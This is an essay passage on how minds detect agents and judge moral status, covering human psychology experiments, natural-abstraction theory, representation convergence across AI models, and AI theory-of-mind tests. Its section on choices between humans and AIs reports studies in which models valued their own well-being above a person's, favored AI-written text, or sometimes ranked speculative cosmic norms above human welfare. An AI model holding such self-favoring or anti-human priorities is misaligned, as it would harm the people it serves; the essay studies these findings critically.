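If a detector evolved to avoid missing predators, it should produce more false alarms when people feel threatened. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this in six experiments with 233 people. They created a sense of threat with disturbing pictures, music from horror films, or a dark basement in virtual reality. Participants then had to detect a walking figure among moving dots, a voice in noise, or intentions in moving shapes. Threat did not increase false detections. In the five experiments that used walkers or voices, people generally leaned toward saying nobody was there.

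The threats in these experiments were weak or moderate, as Maij and colleagues acknowledge, so a person in real danger might behave differently. In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tried a more realistic setting, sending 199 people into a foggy virtual forest that contained no agents and asking them to press a button whenever they noticed a being. People who expected hostile beings were no more likely to falsely detect one than people who expected neutral beings.

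Expectations seem to matter more than fear. In 2026, Szymanek and colleagues asked 74 people whether displays of moving dots contained a human walker made of 12 points. Half the displays did, but the researchers told some participants that 75 percent did and others that 25 percent did. Those who expected more walkers said "yes" more readily, especially when the display had many distracting dots. Overall, though, adding distracting dots made people more inclined to say "no", whereas an overactive detector should make them more inclined to say "yes". The experiment can't fully separate what people saw from what they were willing to report.

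People do make false detections. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which people told to look for faces or letters in pure visual noise reported seeing them more than a third of the time. But the researchers had suggested that something was there, so expectations could also explain the result. Willard and Russell-Wilks write that when people see a face in an ordinary object, the brain corrects the mistake within about a quarter of a second.

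The best recent evidence for over-detection comes from a version of the wolf-and-sheep game. *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) found that people who reported more spiritual experiences were worse at identifying the wolf in time to escape. The paper suggests that these people also saw agency in the randomly moving discs, which made the wolf harder to pick out. That is plausible, but people who were less sensitive to chasing would also get caught more often.

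People may not have a single agent detector. Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2018), in *Seeking the supernatural*, review evidence that separate brain systems respond to faces, bodies, voices and movement. Some of these systems also have other uses. For example, one area that responds strongly to faces also responds to cars in car experts. Van Leeuwen and van Elk accept that these systems misfire easily, but they find no single module that exists only to detect agents. In a 2024 defense of the hypothesis, Atkinson argues that critics have confused its use in explaining how religion began with its use in explaining how religion persists. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that both uses need a bias toward detecting agents, which experiments have not found.

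Willard and Russell-Wilks propose instead that people attribute minds to things like storms when they want an explanation and have no simpler one. They think this takes effort, and that people do it less as science provides other explanations. If so, how many minds an observer sees depends partly on how much it can explain without them. A more capable observer would therefore be less likely to see a mind in a storm, but it would risk overlooking the minds of people only if it also had an easier way to predict them, as Dennett's Martians did.

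### The capacity to act and the capacity to feel

Seeing that something acts is different from thinking that it can feel. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner explored this difference in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). More than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters in an online survey, judging, for example, which was more capable of feeling pain. The survey covered 18 mental capacities and 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, an adult man, a dead woman, a robot and God.

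Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences among the characters. The first, called experience, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, called agency, included self-control, planning, memory and thought. People rated adult humans high on both. They rated a baby high on experience and very low on agency, God the reverse, and the robot as having some agency but almost no experience.

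The two dimensions also corresponded to different moral judgments. The more people thought a character could feel, the more it would upset them to harm it, so they treated the capacity to feel as a mark of a moral patient. They treated the capacity for planning and self-control as a mark of a moral agent, and held characters they thought had more of it more responsible for wrongdoing.

In 2017, Weisman, Dweck and Markman instead found three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. These surveys describe how people think about minds, so they don't establish which beings actually have feelings or whether the capacity to feel is the right test for moral status.

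All the methods an unfamiliar mind could use to identify agents, from watching paths around obstacles to comparing goals with rules, rely on what a system does. They could lead it to rate humans very high on agency, one of Gray, Gray and Wegner's two dimensions, without rating them at all on the other, experience. It might then think of humans much as the survey's respondents thought of the robot, as something that has plans but would not be especially bad to damage.

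### Slow agents and unfamiliar bodies

People easily overlook very slow movement. The tip of a climbing hop plant swings in a circle about once every two hours until it touches something it can climb. It looks still to someone standing in the garden, but in a time-lapse film that runs 1,800 times faster, compressing two hours into four seconds, the same movement looks like searching.

It isn't obvious whether the film reveals agency that observers had missed or makes them see agency that isn't there. Clouds and melting ice can also look alive in time-lapse, and Szego's results suggest that almost any shape will look more alive if it moves faster. A better test would be to move the support and see whether the plant finds a new way to reach it. A patient observer can run that test at any speed.

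Timing also limits how people recognize one another. Szymanek and colleagues report that people can identify a walker from a few moving dots only if the frames follow one another quickly and the dots include the hands and feet, and that the task is much harder when the figure is upside down. People might look almost motionless to a much faster mind, but if it stores its observations, it can replay them faster, as people do with time-lapse footage of plants.

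Unfamiliar bodies cause a different problem. The 12 points in a display of a human walker mostly mark joints, but an octopus has no skeleton, so it has no fixed joints to mark. About two-thirds of its neurons are in its arms, which can do a good deal without instructions from the brain. Someone used to animals with one head and a fixed shape might not know whether to watch the whole octopus or a single arm. Even so, few people who watch an octopus open a jar doubt that it is trying to get the food. They have more trouble telling whether it is in pain, because it has no expression they know how to read.

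Insects are small as well as unfamiliar, but people can see that a wasp is heading for a glass of juice, so size doesn't necessarily prevent them from recognizing it as an agent. That recognition doesn't guarantee concern for an animal's welfare. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers octopuses, crabs and every vertebrate other than humans, but not insects. People seem to have more trouble judging the feelings of octopuses and insects than noticing their goals.

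### Failing to see other people

Psychologists use "dehumanization" to mean perceiving or treating people as less than human. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) summarizes research that divides it into several parts, including disgust, comparisons with animals or machines, and denying that people can feel, think or affect their surroundings. Comparing people to vermin combines some of these parts and presents those people as a threat that acts without thought or emotion.

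In 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske looked for signs of dehumanization by scanning the brains of ten people as they viewed photographs of members of various social groups. The medial prefrontal cortex, which usually becomes active when people think about others, responded to every group except those that viewers tend to see as both hostile and incompetent, such as homeless people and drug addicts. Harris and Fiske concluded that the viewers were not fully perceiving these people as human.

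In a second study, published in 2007, Harris and Fiske again found a weaker response to such groups when participants estimated people's ages, but the region became active when participants had to judge what food each person would like. This suggests that participants could think about these people's minds but didn't until the task required it. The evidence is thin, because both studies were small and came from the same researchers. Low activity in this region also doesn't prove that someone has failed to see a mind, since the region does many other things.

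Another body of evidence has held up less well. Many psychologists had found that people attribute more distinctively human qualities to their own group than to other groups. In 2021, Florence Enock and colleagues pointed out that these studies listed too few unpleasant qualities. When they included human faults such as spitefulness, participants attributed more of those to the other group. The participants seemed to dislike the other group but didn't think its members were less human.

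Some philosophers and psychologists go further and argue that cruelty often depends on seeing the victim as a person. Kate Manne points out that people who humiliate others often see them as rivals, traitors or upstarts, which are roles that only a person can have. A guard who humiliates a prisoner by forcing them to crawl assumes that the prisoner can feel shame.

Both accounts may be partly right. In 2022, Alexander Landry and colleagues analyzed how Nazi propaganda described the minds of Jews. Before the Holocaust, the propaganda referred less and less to Jews' capacity to feel. After the mass killing began, it attributed more planning and intention to them. The propagandists presented their victims as more capable agents while giving readers little reason to care what happened to them.

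Even word choice can affect moral concern. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which some people answered questions about "gay and lesbian rights" and others about "homosexual rights". Those who read "homosexual" were less supportive, and people with strongly authoritarian views accounted for most of the difference. Everyone knew the questions were about human beings, so better recognition of agents would not have changed the result.

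### A detector with different costs

Another mind's detector could differ from the human one in the speeds and body shapes it handles best, and in how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake. Suppose an AI controls the robots in a dark warehouse and has to decide whether to stop one when its sensors pick up an unclear shape. Stopping for a stack of boxes wastes a minute of work. If the AI treats hitting a person as 10,000 times as bad as that, then by the formula for the bear it should stop whenever the chance of a person is above about 0.01 percent. If it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, it will stop only when the chance is above 50 percent.

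Both versions of the AI have the same sensors and could make the same estimate, but one would hit many more people. How much a mind cares about humans can therefore affect how readily it acts as if they are there, and probably how hard it checks. A mind that gives human interests no weight has little reason to get better at noticing humans, so the four steps from noticing a human to protecting one are not strictly in order.

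These thresholds matter mainly when the data are poor. In good light, either version could be 99.9 percent sure that the shape was a person, and both would stop. The human experiments give no reason to think that a capable mind with good data would miss people. Humans are much larger than the insects that people notice every day, and humans walk around obstacles put in their way.

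## What separately trained AI systems recognize, and whom they favor

The people who watched Heider and Simmel's triangles were all human, so their agreement can't show whether other minds would also see agents there. Researchers can also study AI systems, which companies build to different designs and train separately, sometimes on different kinds of data. If these systems still arrived at the same categories, that would be some evidence that the categories reflect the world and not only the human brain.

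The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, predicts that different learners will settle on the same high-level concepts because the same summaries of the world are useful to all of them. Temperature, for example, lets an engineer, an alien or an AI predict what a gas will do without tracking its molecules, whatever their goals. If "person" is a summary of this kind, an AI with sensor data on a city would have a reason to form the concept.

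### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. A latent is something that a mind adds to its model to explain what it observes, without observing it directly. A natural latent meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once an observer knows the latent, the parts of the world that it explains are independent, so learning about one part gives no further information about another.
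2. Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to work out the latent, so an observer with two parts could lose either one and still recover it.

If X₁ and X₂ are the parts and Λ is the latent, the conditions are:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first equation has the same form as the Markov blanket equation. In the second, f₁ and f₂ are the rules for working out the latent from each part.

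Suppose a box contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 75 percent of the time and one that lands heads 25 percent of the time. Someone takes out a coin and flips it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon. The two batches of flips are the parts, and the kind of coin is the latent. The morning's flips help predict the afternoon's only if the observer doesn't already know the kind of coin, so the first condition holds exactly. The second holds almost exactly, because the side that comes up more often in either batch reveals the kind of coin with less than a one in ten million chance of error.

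Other concepts meet only one of the conditions. "The kind of coin and the result of the first flip" makes the batches independent, but an observer can't recover the first flip from the afternoon's batch. "It is a coin" is easy to recover from either batch, but an observer who knows only that can still use the morning's flips to predict the afternoon's.

Suppose Alice explains the flips by the kind of coin, and Bob explains them in some way Alice has never heard of. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's. Bob's latent makes the two batches independent, so it must capture everything that links them. The kind of coin shows up in both batches, so it is part of what links them.

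Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the morning's flips as his latent, because an observer who has that record can't learn anything more about the morning from the afternoon. He could also use the record of the afternoon's flips. Alice's latent follows from each of these choices only if she can recover it from either batch alone, which is the second condition.

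The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts.
- They divide the world into the same two parts.
- Each one's latent fully explains the connection between the parts.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Her two answers nearly always match, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her first answer, compared with one bit for the result of a fair flip. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about twice that uncertainty, or 0.12 bits, about what Carol found.

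Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss whether "person" or "agent" is a natural latent, and they note that some sets of observations have none. The woman who walks to her office shows why it is hard to tell whether a concept qualifies. Where she works can be inferred from either her morning route or her route after lunch, and it explains much of the similarity between them. But her shoes, her mood and the weather also affect both walks, so the two routes aren't fully independent even once we know where she works.

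The theorem assumes that both observers divide the world in the same way, which limits what it implies about recognizing people. That division is one of the choices Abel and colleagues thought an observer had to make first. A mind that divided a city into districts and tracked the heat in each might find that the weather and the working day linked the districts. It would share those two concepts with people but lack the concept of a resident.

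The theorem also leaves open whether Bob ever uses the concept his latent contains. If he has the complete record of the morning, he never needs to count the heads. Nozick's Martians are in the same position, because their data on every particle would determine where the woman works even if they never thought of her as working anywhere. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a mind with limited capacity will tend to store the natural latent itself, because it is the smallest summary that explains the connection. This is a good reason to expect natural latents in any AI that people could build, but Wentworth and Lorell offer it as an intuition and don't prove it.

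### How alike the models are

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. They reported this convergence even between models trained on images and models trained on text.

A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, and two inputs are near each other if their lists are similar. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers can give photos to the first and the photos' captions to the second. For each photo, they find its ten nearest neighbors in the image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in the language model. If four of the ten match, the photo's score is 0.4, and the models' overall score is the average across all the photos. With n photos and k neighbors, two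 unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) by chance, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 photos and ten neighbors. Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities. The most widely used is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways large models can look alike by accident. Larger models represent each photo with a longer list of numbers, and for a fixed number of photos, longer lists raise CKA scores even between unrelated models. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and two with 60 have 3,600, so the best match tends to improve even if the models have nothing more in common.

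The team corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photos, and recalculating the scores each time. They counted a pair of models' real score only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. Most of the convergence on whole-pattern measures disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were close together, but not about how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

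Even the agreement about neighbors depends on the number of photos. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of samples from 1,024 to millions, image and language models agreed less about a small, fixed number of nearest neighbors, but their agreement about the nearest 1 percent stayed stable. With a million photos, the nearest 1 percent is a group of 10,000, so the models agreed about broad neighborhoods but much less about the closest matches. This is partly because one photo can have many good captions and one caption can fit many photos. Broad agreement might be enough to separate people from cars, but an AI that wanted to protect a particular resident would also have to distinguish her from other residents.

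Models can also resemble one another because engineers built them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Trained models had a CKA score of 0.612, while untrained models, whose parameters were random, scored 0.864. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared designs and data. The untrained models' score may exaggerate the effect of design, since Gröger and colleagues found that CKA can be high by chance. But it shows that a high score alone is not evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

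Other researchers are more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it notes that different measures give inconsistent results. Both sides could be right if models share some structure for some reason other than having all learned how reality is organized. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models might converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data, but denies that this would reveal a single underlying reality.

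The most important weakness in applying this evidence to a very different mind is again that people produced the data. People decided what to photograph and what to write about, and they are mostly interested in other people, so the sources that image models and language models learn from are less independent than they may seem. A better test would compare these models with systems trained on sensor data that nobody had selected or labeled. If those systems also grouped people together, despite being built differently, the natural abstraction hypothesis would have much stronger support.

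### Whether models see agents in movement

A model can have a category for the people in photos and stories and still be unable to recognize an agent by how it moves. A mind with only sensor data would have to recognize agents by their movement, and researchers have begun to test AI systems on this ability with the displays that psychologists use on humans.

Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, tested six models on displays in which a few dots marked the joints of a moving person. The models had to choose which of three actions the dots showed. On clips of one person, they were right 34 to 41 percent of the time, barely better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. People were right 93 percent of the time, but only two people took the test. Each model also saw just eight small, consecutive frames from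 the middle of a clip, which could make a slow action such as mopping a floor very hard to identify.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 12 silent animations of two triangles. In four animations, one triangle persuades, mocks or tricks the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the other four, both drift at random. The models saw 16 numbered stills from each animation and described what happened. Three other AI models then rated, from 0 to 5, how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

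The nine models averaged 2.31 for the animations of persuasion and trickery, and none reached the published average of 4.3 for typical adults. They averaged 1.97 for the chases and 0.92 for random drifting, so they distinguished agents from drifting shapes to some extent. Four of the models also received the stills in reverse order, and their average scores hardly changed, whereas Heider and Simmel's viewers told quite different stories when the film ran backward. The models may therefore have responded more to the general look of the movement than to which triangle was influencing the other.

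The way the stills were presented explains some of these results. Five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuading triangles, less to the chasing ones and the least to the drifting ones when the stills were numbered, but none did when they weren't. In addition, the human scores came from human raters, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check how closely their AI raters would agree with people on these descriptions.

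Zhang and colleagues gave the same models a second task to test whether they would use what they knew about another viewer. Each scene showed three blocks on a table, with a screen hiding one of them from a figure on the far side. The models correctly identified the blocks the figure could see 71 percent of the time. But when the hidden block was the largest and the figure asked for the largest block to be moved, the models had to infer that it meant the largest one it could see. They got this right only 12 percent of the time, and usually chose the hidden block. Seven of the nine models never succeeded, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did.

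When the researchers removed the screen, all seven retested models answered correctly at least 11 times out of 12, so they had understood the instruction. Reminding the models to work out what the figure could see before choosing a block raised their average score from 12 to 59 percent. People make this mistake too; in a related experiment, adults reached for the hidden object 24 percent of the time and six-year-olds 52 percent. But the models' results show that a system can represent someone's point of view correctly and still ignore it when it acts.

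*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used videos of two shapes pushing objects around and helping or hindering each other, in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Human viewers identified the shapes' goals 78 percent of the time and their relationship 89 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, particularly when the shapes competed for the same object. A neural network trained on similar videos also did worse. The network never identified the relationship correctly in those competitions and often mistook them for cooperation, because two shapes in a tug-of-war move together much as partners do.

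A program called SIMPLE came close to human accuracy on most of the videos. It guesses each shape's goal and strength, simulates what would happen if the guess were right, and favors the guesses that best reproduce the video. This is good evidence that goals help to predict such movements, but not that a system would discover goals for itself, because SIMPLE's designers built in the concept of an agent, the physics of the scene and the possible goals.

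### Whether models expect living things to have goals

The clearest progress is on a test adapted from Amanda Woodward's experiments with infants. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) uses videos in which an actor moves to one of two objects, and the objects then trade places. A girl or a dog should next go to the same object as before, while a ball pushed by a pendulum should go to the same place, whichever object is there now. The researchers showed 100 videos of each kind to people and to eight models.

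Because there are only two possible answers, a model could do well on one kind of video by always giving the same answer. A more informative measure is the difference between how often each model expected living and nonliving actors to follow the object. The last column of this table gives that difference, calculated from the published scores.

| | Right about living actors (%) | Right about nonliving actors (%) | How much more often it expected living actors to follow the object (percentage points) |
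|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

The stronger model from each company clearly treated living and nonliving actors differently, and the weaker one didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 expected living actors to follow the object 37 percent of the time, which looks low, but it expected this of nonliving actors only 6 percent of the time. It seems to have distinguished between the two while also strongly tending to expect every actor to repeat its path. Companies have released more capable models since, so current systems probably do at least as well.

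This still doesn't test agent detection alone, because the actors were recognizable pictures. A model could identify a dog by its shape and then apply what it had read about dogs, which it couldn't do with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Treger and Ullman also ran an experiment closer to that mind's situation. They trained pairs of neural networks to predict where actors would go. One network in each pair received an "animate" or "inanimate" label for every actor, with no explanation of what the labels meant. The other received no labels, although it could have worked out the distinction because the two kinds of actor always behaved differently. With 320 training examples, the network with labels predicted perfectly, while the other was about 80 percent accurate. Four times as many examples raised the second network's accuracy only to 87 percent. When the researchers retrained both on actors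 new to the networks, the one with labels was soon perfect again, and the other reached 65 percent.

These results count against a simple version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The distinction between living and nonliving actors was the most useful one available, but a network still didn't learn it reliably. It may have memorized what particular actors did. But when the researchers added evidence of which actors could move by themselves, the network trained without labels improved from about 60 to 85 percent as they gave it more examples. A highly capable AI would learn from vastly more data, so the experiment is better evidence that the category takes many examples to learn than that such an AI would miss it.

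### Choices between humans and AIs

AI systems that recognize people may still favor something else over them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then gave the outcomes whatever values best predicted the models' answers. The larger models' answers fit a single scale of values better than the smaller models' did. By this measure, GPT-4o valued the lives of people in some countries above those in others, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

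These values are less reliable than they look. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't answer that they matter equally, so a slight but consistent lean toward one wording can look like a moral preference. The researchers also estimated exchange rates between lives using a curve on which each doubling of the number saved adds the same amount of value. If one group's lead in value equals three doublings, one life in that group counts as much as eight in the other, so a small difference in value can produce a large ratio. A model's choices in a questionnaire also may not match what it would do if it had real control over outcomes.

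Walter Laurito and colleagues, also in 2025, found a bias that could affect people sooner. They had language models choose between two products, two research papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. The models chose the item with the AI's description more often than human judges did. The comparison with human judges matters because the AI descriptions might simply have been better written. But there were few judges, and people and models may prefer different qualities in writing, regardless of who wrote it.

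A preference for AI writing is different from a preference for AIs, but it could still do harm. If a company used a language model to screen job applications, someone who wrote their own cover letter might lose to an equally good candidate who had used a chatbot.

### Human welfare against cosmic norms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that advanced civilizations elsewhere may share norms that humans and their AIs ought to respect. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests how far models would follow such norms at humans' expense. AI models wrote the test's 30 scenarios using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each one, a model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering, and following these norms.

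The models first answered without special instructions, then again after reading a set of principles for a superintelligent AI. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, six AI delegates drafted these principles. Five represented ethical outlooks such as Kantian ethics and consequentialism, and the sixth represented cosmic norms. One version of the principles gave cosmic norms a 90 percent chance of existing, and another gave them a 10 percent chance.

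Without the principles, few models put the cosmic norms first. Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare in 53 percent of cases, reducing suffering in 40 percent and the cosmic norms in 7 percent. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare about 20 percentage points more often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Among the leading companies' models, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic norms most often, in 18 percent of cases.

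The 90 percent version affected even closely related models differently. This table shows how the choices of three Claude models changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Human welfare | Less suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Gemini 3 Pro changed much more. It chose the cosmic norms in 35 percent of cases after reading the 90 percent version and in about 3 percent after reading the 10 percent version. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more inclined to protect human welfare, with or without the principles.

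The principles sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. In a scenario called the Empathy Engine, following the cosmic norms meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that had chosen the norms when given no instructions switched to reducing suffering after reading the 90 percent version of the principles, because it also gave absolute priority to preventing severe harm.

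In another part of the project, models discussed Bostrom's idea at length. Claude Opus 4.1 played both sides of a debate, and the side instructed to be more sympathetic to cosmic norms had essentially given up by the 24th turn. Even Gemini tended to justify its boldest proposals by arguing that they would help human civilization survive.

The post calls this work exploratory, and its numbers are too rough to rank the models precisely. Most of the results come from three runs. Each of the 30 scenarios is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the whole change in Claude Opus 4.6 amounts to about one different answer. The scenarios resemble fiction that was probably in the models' training data, and the models' answers may reflect how such stories usually end. Reducing suffering can also protect humans, so a model that chose it wasn't necessarily giving humans lower priority.

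The larger differences are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from the same company and surely both know what a human is, yet they differed by 20 points in how often they put human welfare first. Giving Gemini 3 Pro the 90 percent version of the principles changed its rate by almost as much. Nearest-neighbor tests suggest that models from different companies broadly agree about which things are similar. Their priorities seem to vary much more, and to depend on how a company trained each version and what users tell it.

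## Which properties would make a being count morally

AI models can identify the same beings as human and still give that fact different weight. A mind that detects humans perfectly will protect them for their own sake only if it detects a property that it treats as a reason to do so. Philosophers disagree about which property that should be, and their main candidates apply to very different sets of beings.

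### Five candidates

The broadest candidate is being alive. Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, argues for an ethics centered on living things, each of which has a good of its own, meaning that it can be helped or harmed regardless of how anyone else is affected. In Taylor's view, trees have no knowledge, desires or feelings, but a bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots still harms the tree. Taylor accepts that people may sometimes sacrifice an organism for the good of others, including humans, but holds that they must always give its good some weight.

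Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, draws the line at sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A stone kicked along the road has no interests because it can't suffer, while a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Singer thinks that equal suffering deserves equal consideration whoever feels it, and that drawing the line at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin color.

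Some philosophers think that having goals also makes a being count morally. Other beings can frustrate an agent's goals whether or not the agent feels anything when it fails. In *Agential value*, Delon holds that all sentient beings and all agents have welfare and moral status, including any that are only one or the other.

Kant's criterion is much narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based the dignity of rational beings on autonomy (the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning) and held that people may use beings without it merely as means. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) defends a related account from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a person can understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved by them, and can also form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity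 requires sentience, so an AI could be a person in principle, although they don't think any current system is one.

Mark Coeckelbergh thinks instead that moral status grows out of social practices, which might include naming a dog and mourning it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,163 people that supports a relational approach. An AI's physical body, helpful behavior, independent decisions and emotional expression all affected how much moral consideration people thought it deserved. But people's judgments about which beings deserve moral consideration may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes reasons based on moral status from reasons based on relationships. A parent has one reason not to kill their child that applies to everyone, including an intelligent Martian, and a further reason that comes from being the parent.

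This table applies each criterion to six cases. It sets aside disputes over what is alive and uses "goals" in the broad sense.

| | Alive | Can suffer | Has goals | Rational person | Has relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some beings |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | Simple ones | Not yet | Yes, with family |
| Bacterium | Yes | Very unlikely | Yes | No | No |
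| Ant colony | Yes | Disputed, even for single ants | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Company | No | Only its members | Yes | Only through its members | With staff and customers |
| AI agent | No | Unknown | Yes | Not yet | With some users |

### Broad criteria and narrow ones

Life and goals are the easiest of these properties to detect, and every human in the table has both, but so do bacteria. Antibiotics can save one patient by killing trillions of bacteria, and a mind that gave every organism's survival equal weight could not approve of the treatment. Taylor's rule that each organism's good has *some* weight would permit it, but another principle would have to give the patient priority. A mind that protected anything with goals would face a similar problem when a company wanted to demolish someone's house, because the company has goals too.

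Kant's criterion picks out human adults much more clearly, but it is harder to apply by observing behavior. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who never overcharges. He would set the same prices whether he cared about fairness or only about his reputation, so a customer can't tell his motive from the prices. The criterion also leaves out infants. Killing a baby would still wrong its parents, but that isn't a reason to protect the baby for its own sake.

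One fix is to count anyone who could *develop* sophisticated reasoning. Critics reply that potential doesn't usually confer rights, since a potential US president has no right to command the military. The fix also excludes people with severe and permanent cognitive impairments, and lowering the standard enough to include them would also include most animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey suggests that no existing theory fully explains why all these humans should have a higher moral status than most animals.

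Singer uses the same difficulty to argue for animals. He asks whether a scientist who experiments on apes, cats or mice would do the same to an orphaned human infant, who is less aware than these animals of what is happening. If the scientist would not, he says, they are simply favoring their own species.

A mind could avoid all this by using membership in the human species as its criterion, which would cover every human and nothing else. Singer calls such a preference speciesism and compares it to racism. Many people think that favoring one's own species is reasonable, but an AI that reasoned the same way would favor AIs, so that defense wouldn't help humans.

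### Why behavior does not settle who is sentient

Sentience seems to fit humans better than the other criteria do. It covers infants as well as adults, and it probably excludes bacteria and companies. But it is hard to tell which beings are sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that we don't know what consciousness is, "which entities have it, or how to test for it".

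Behavior shows what a being pursues more clearly than what it feels. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers cites neuroscientists who find that wanting and liking have separate brain systems, and that either can operate without the other. Someone lighting another cigarette clearly wants it but may not enjoy it. The most extreme case is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts just like a human but has no experience. Nobody knows of a real one, but no test of behavior could detect one, because it would say and do whatever a human would.

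Complete data on the brain would be of limited help in deciding which beings are conscious. Some philosophers and scientists think the right computation is enough for consciousness, while others, such as Anil Seth, think it depends on the workings of living tissue. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also cite Ned Block, who holds that nobody can yet say which matters. A mind with a record of every nerve signal in a city would have the same problem, since the record would describe both the computation and the tissue.

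For people, this uncertainty mostly concerns animals and machines. A person knows from their own case that at least one human brain produces experience, and other people's brains are very similar. A sentient alien could also reason from its own case, but it would have less reason to extend the conclusion to humans, whose bodies might have little in common with its own. A mind with no experience would not have its own case to reason from.

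People seem to learn what pain is partly by feeling it, so an AI that had never felt anything might lack the concept and not know what to look for in humans. It could notice that people pull their hands away from hot stoves and treat this as one more way that bodies avoid damage.

The natural reply is that a mind without experience could learn the concept of pain from human reports. Someone blind from birth can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, that red and orange are similar, and that an instrument can tell red paint from green. People also describe which injuries hurt most, what relieves the pain, and what they would give up to avoid it. The mind could use these reports to find the brain activity that goes with pain, and then detect the same activity in an infant who can't report anything. An AI trained on human writing would start with much of this knowledge.

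The reply convincingly explains how the mind could have a usable concept of pain. It could reliably track "what humans call pain", much as most people talk about gold and rely on chemists to identify it. But it would have to take people's word that the activity feels like something, and zombies would give the same reports. The method would also become less reliable with beings less like humans. An AI's reports of pain would be especially weak evidence, because it could have learned to produce them from human descriptions.

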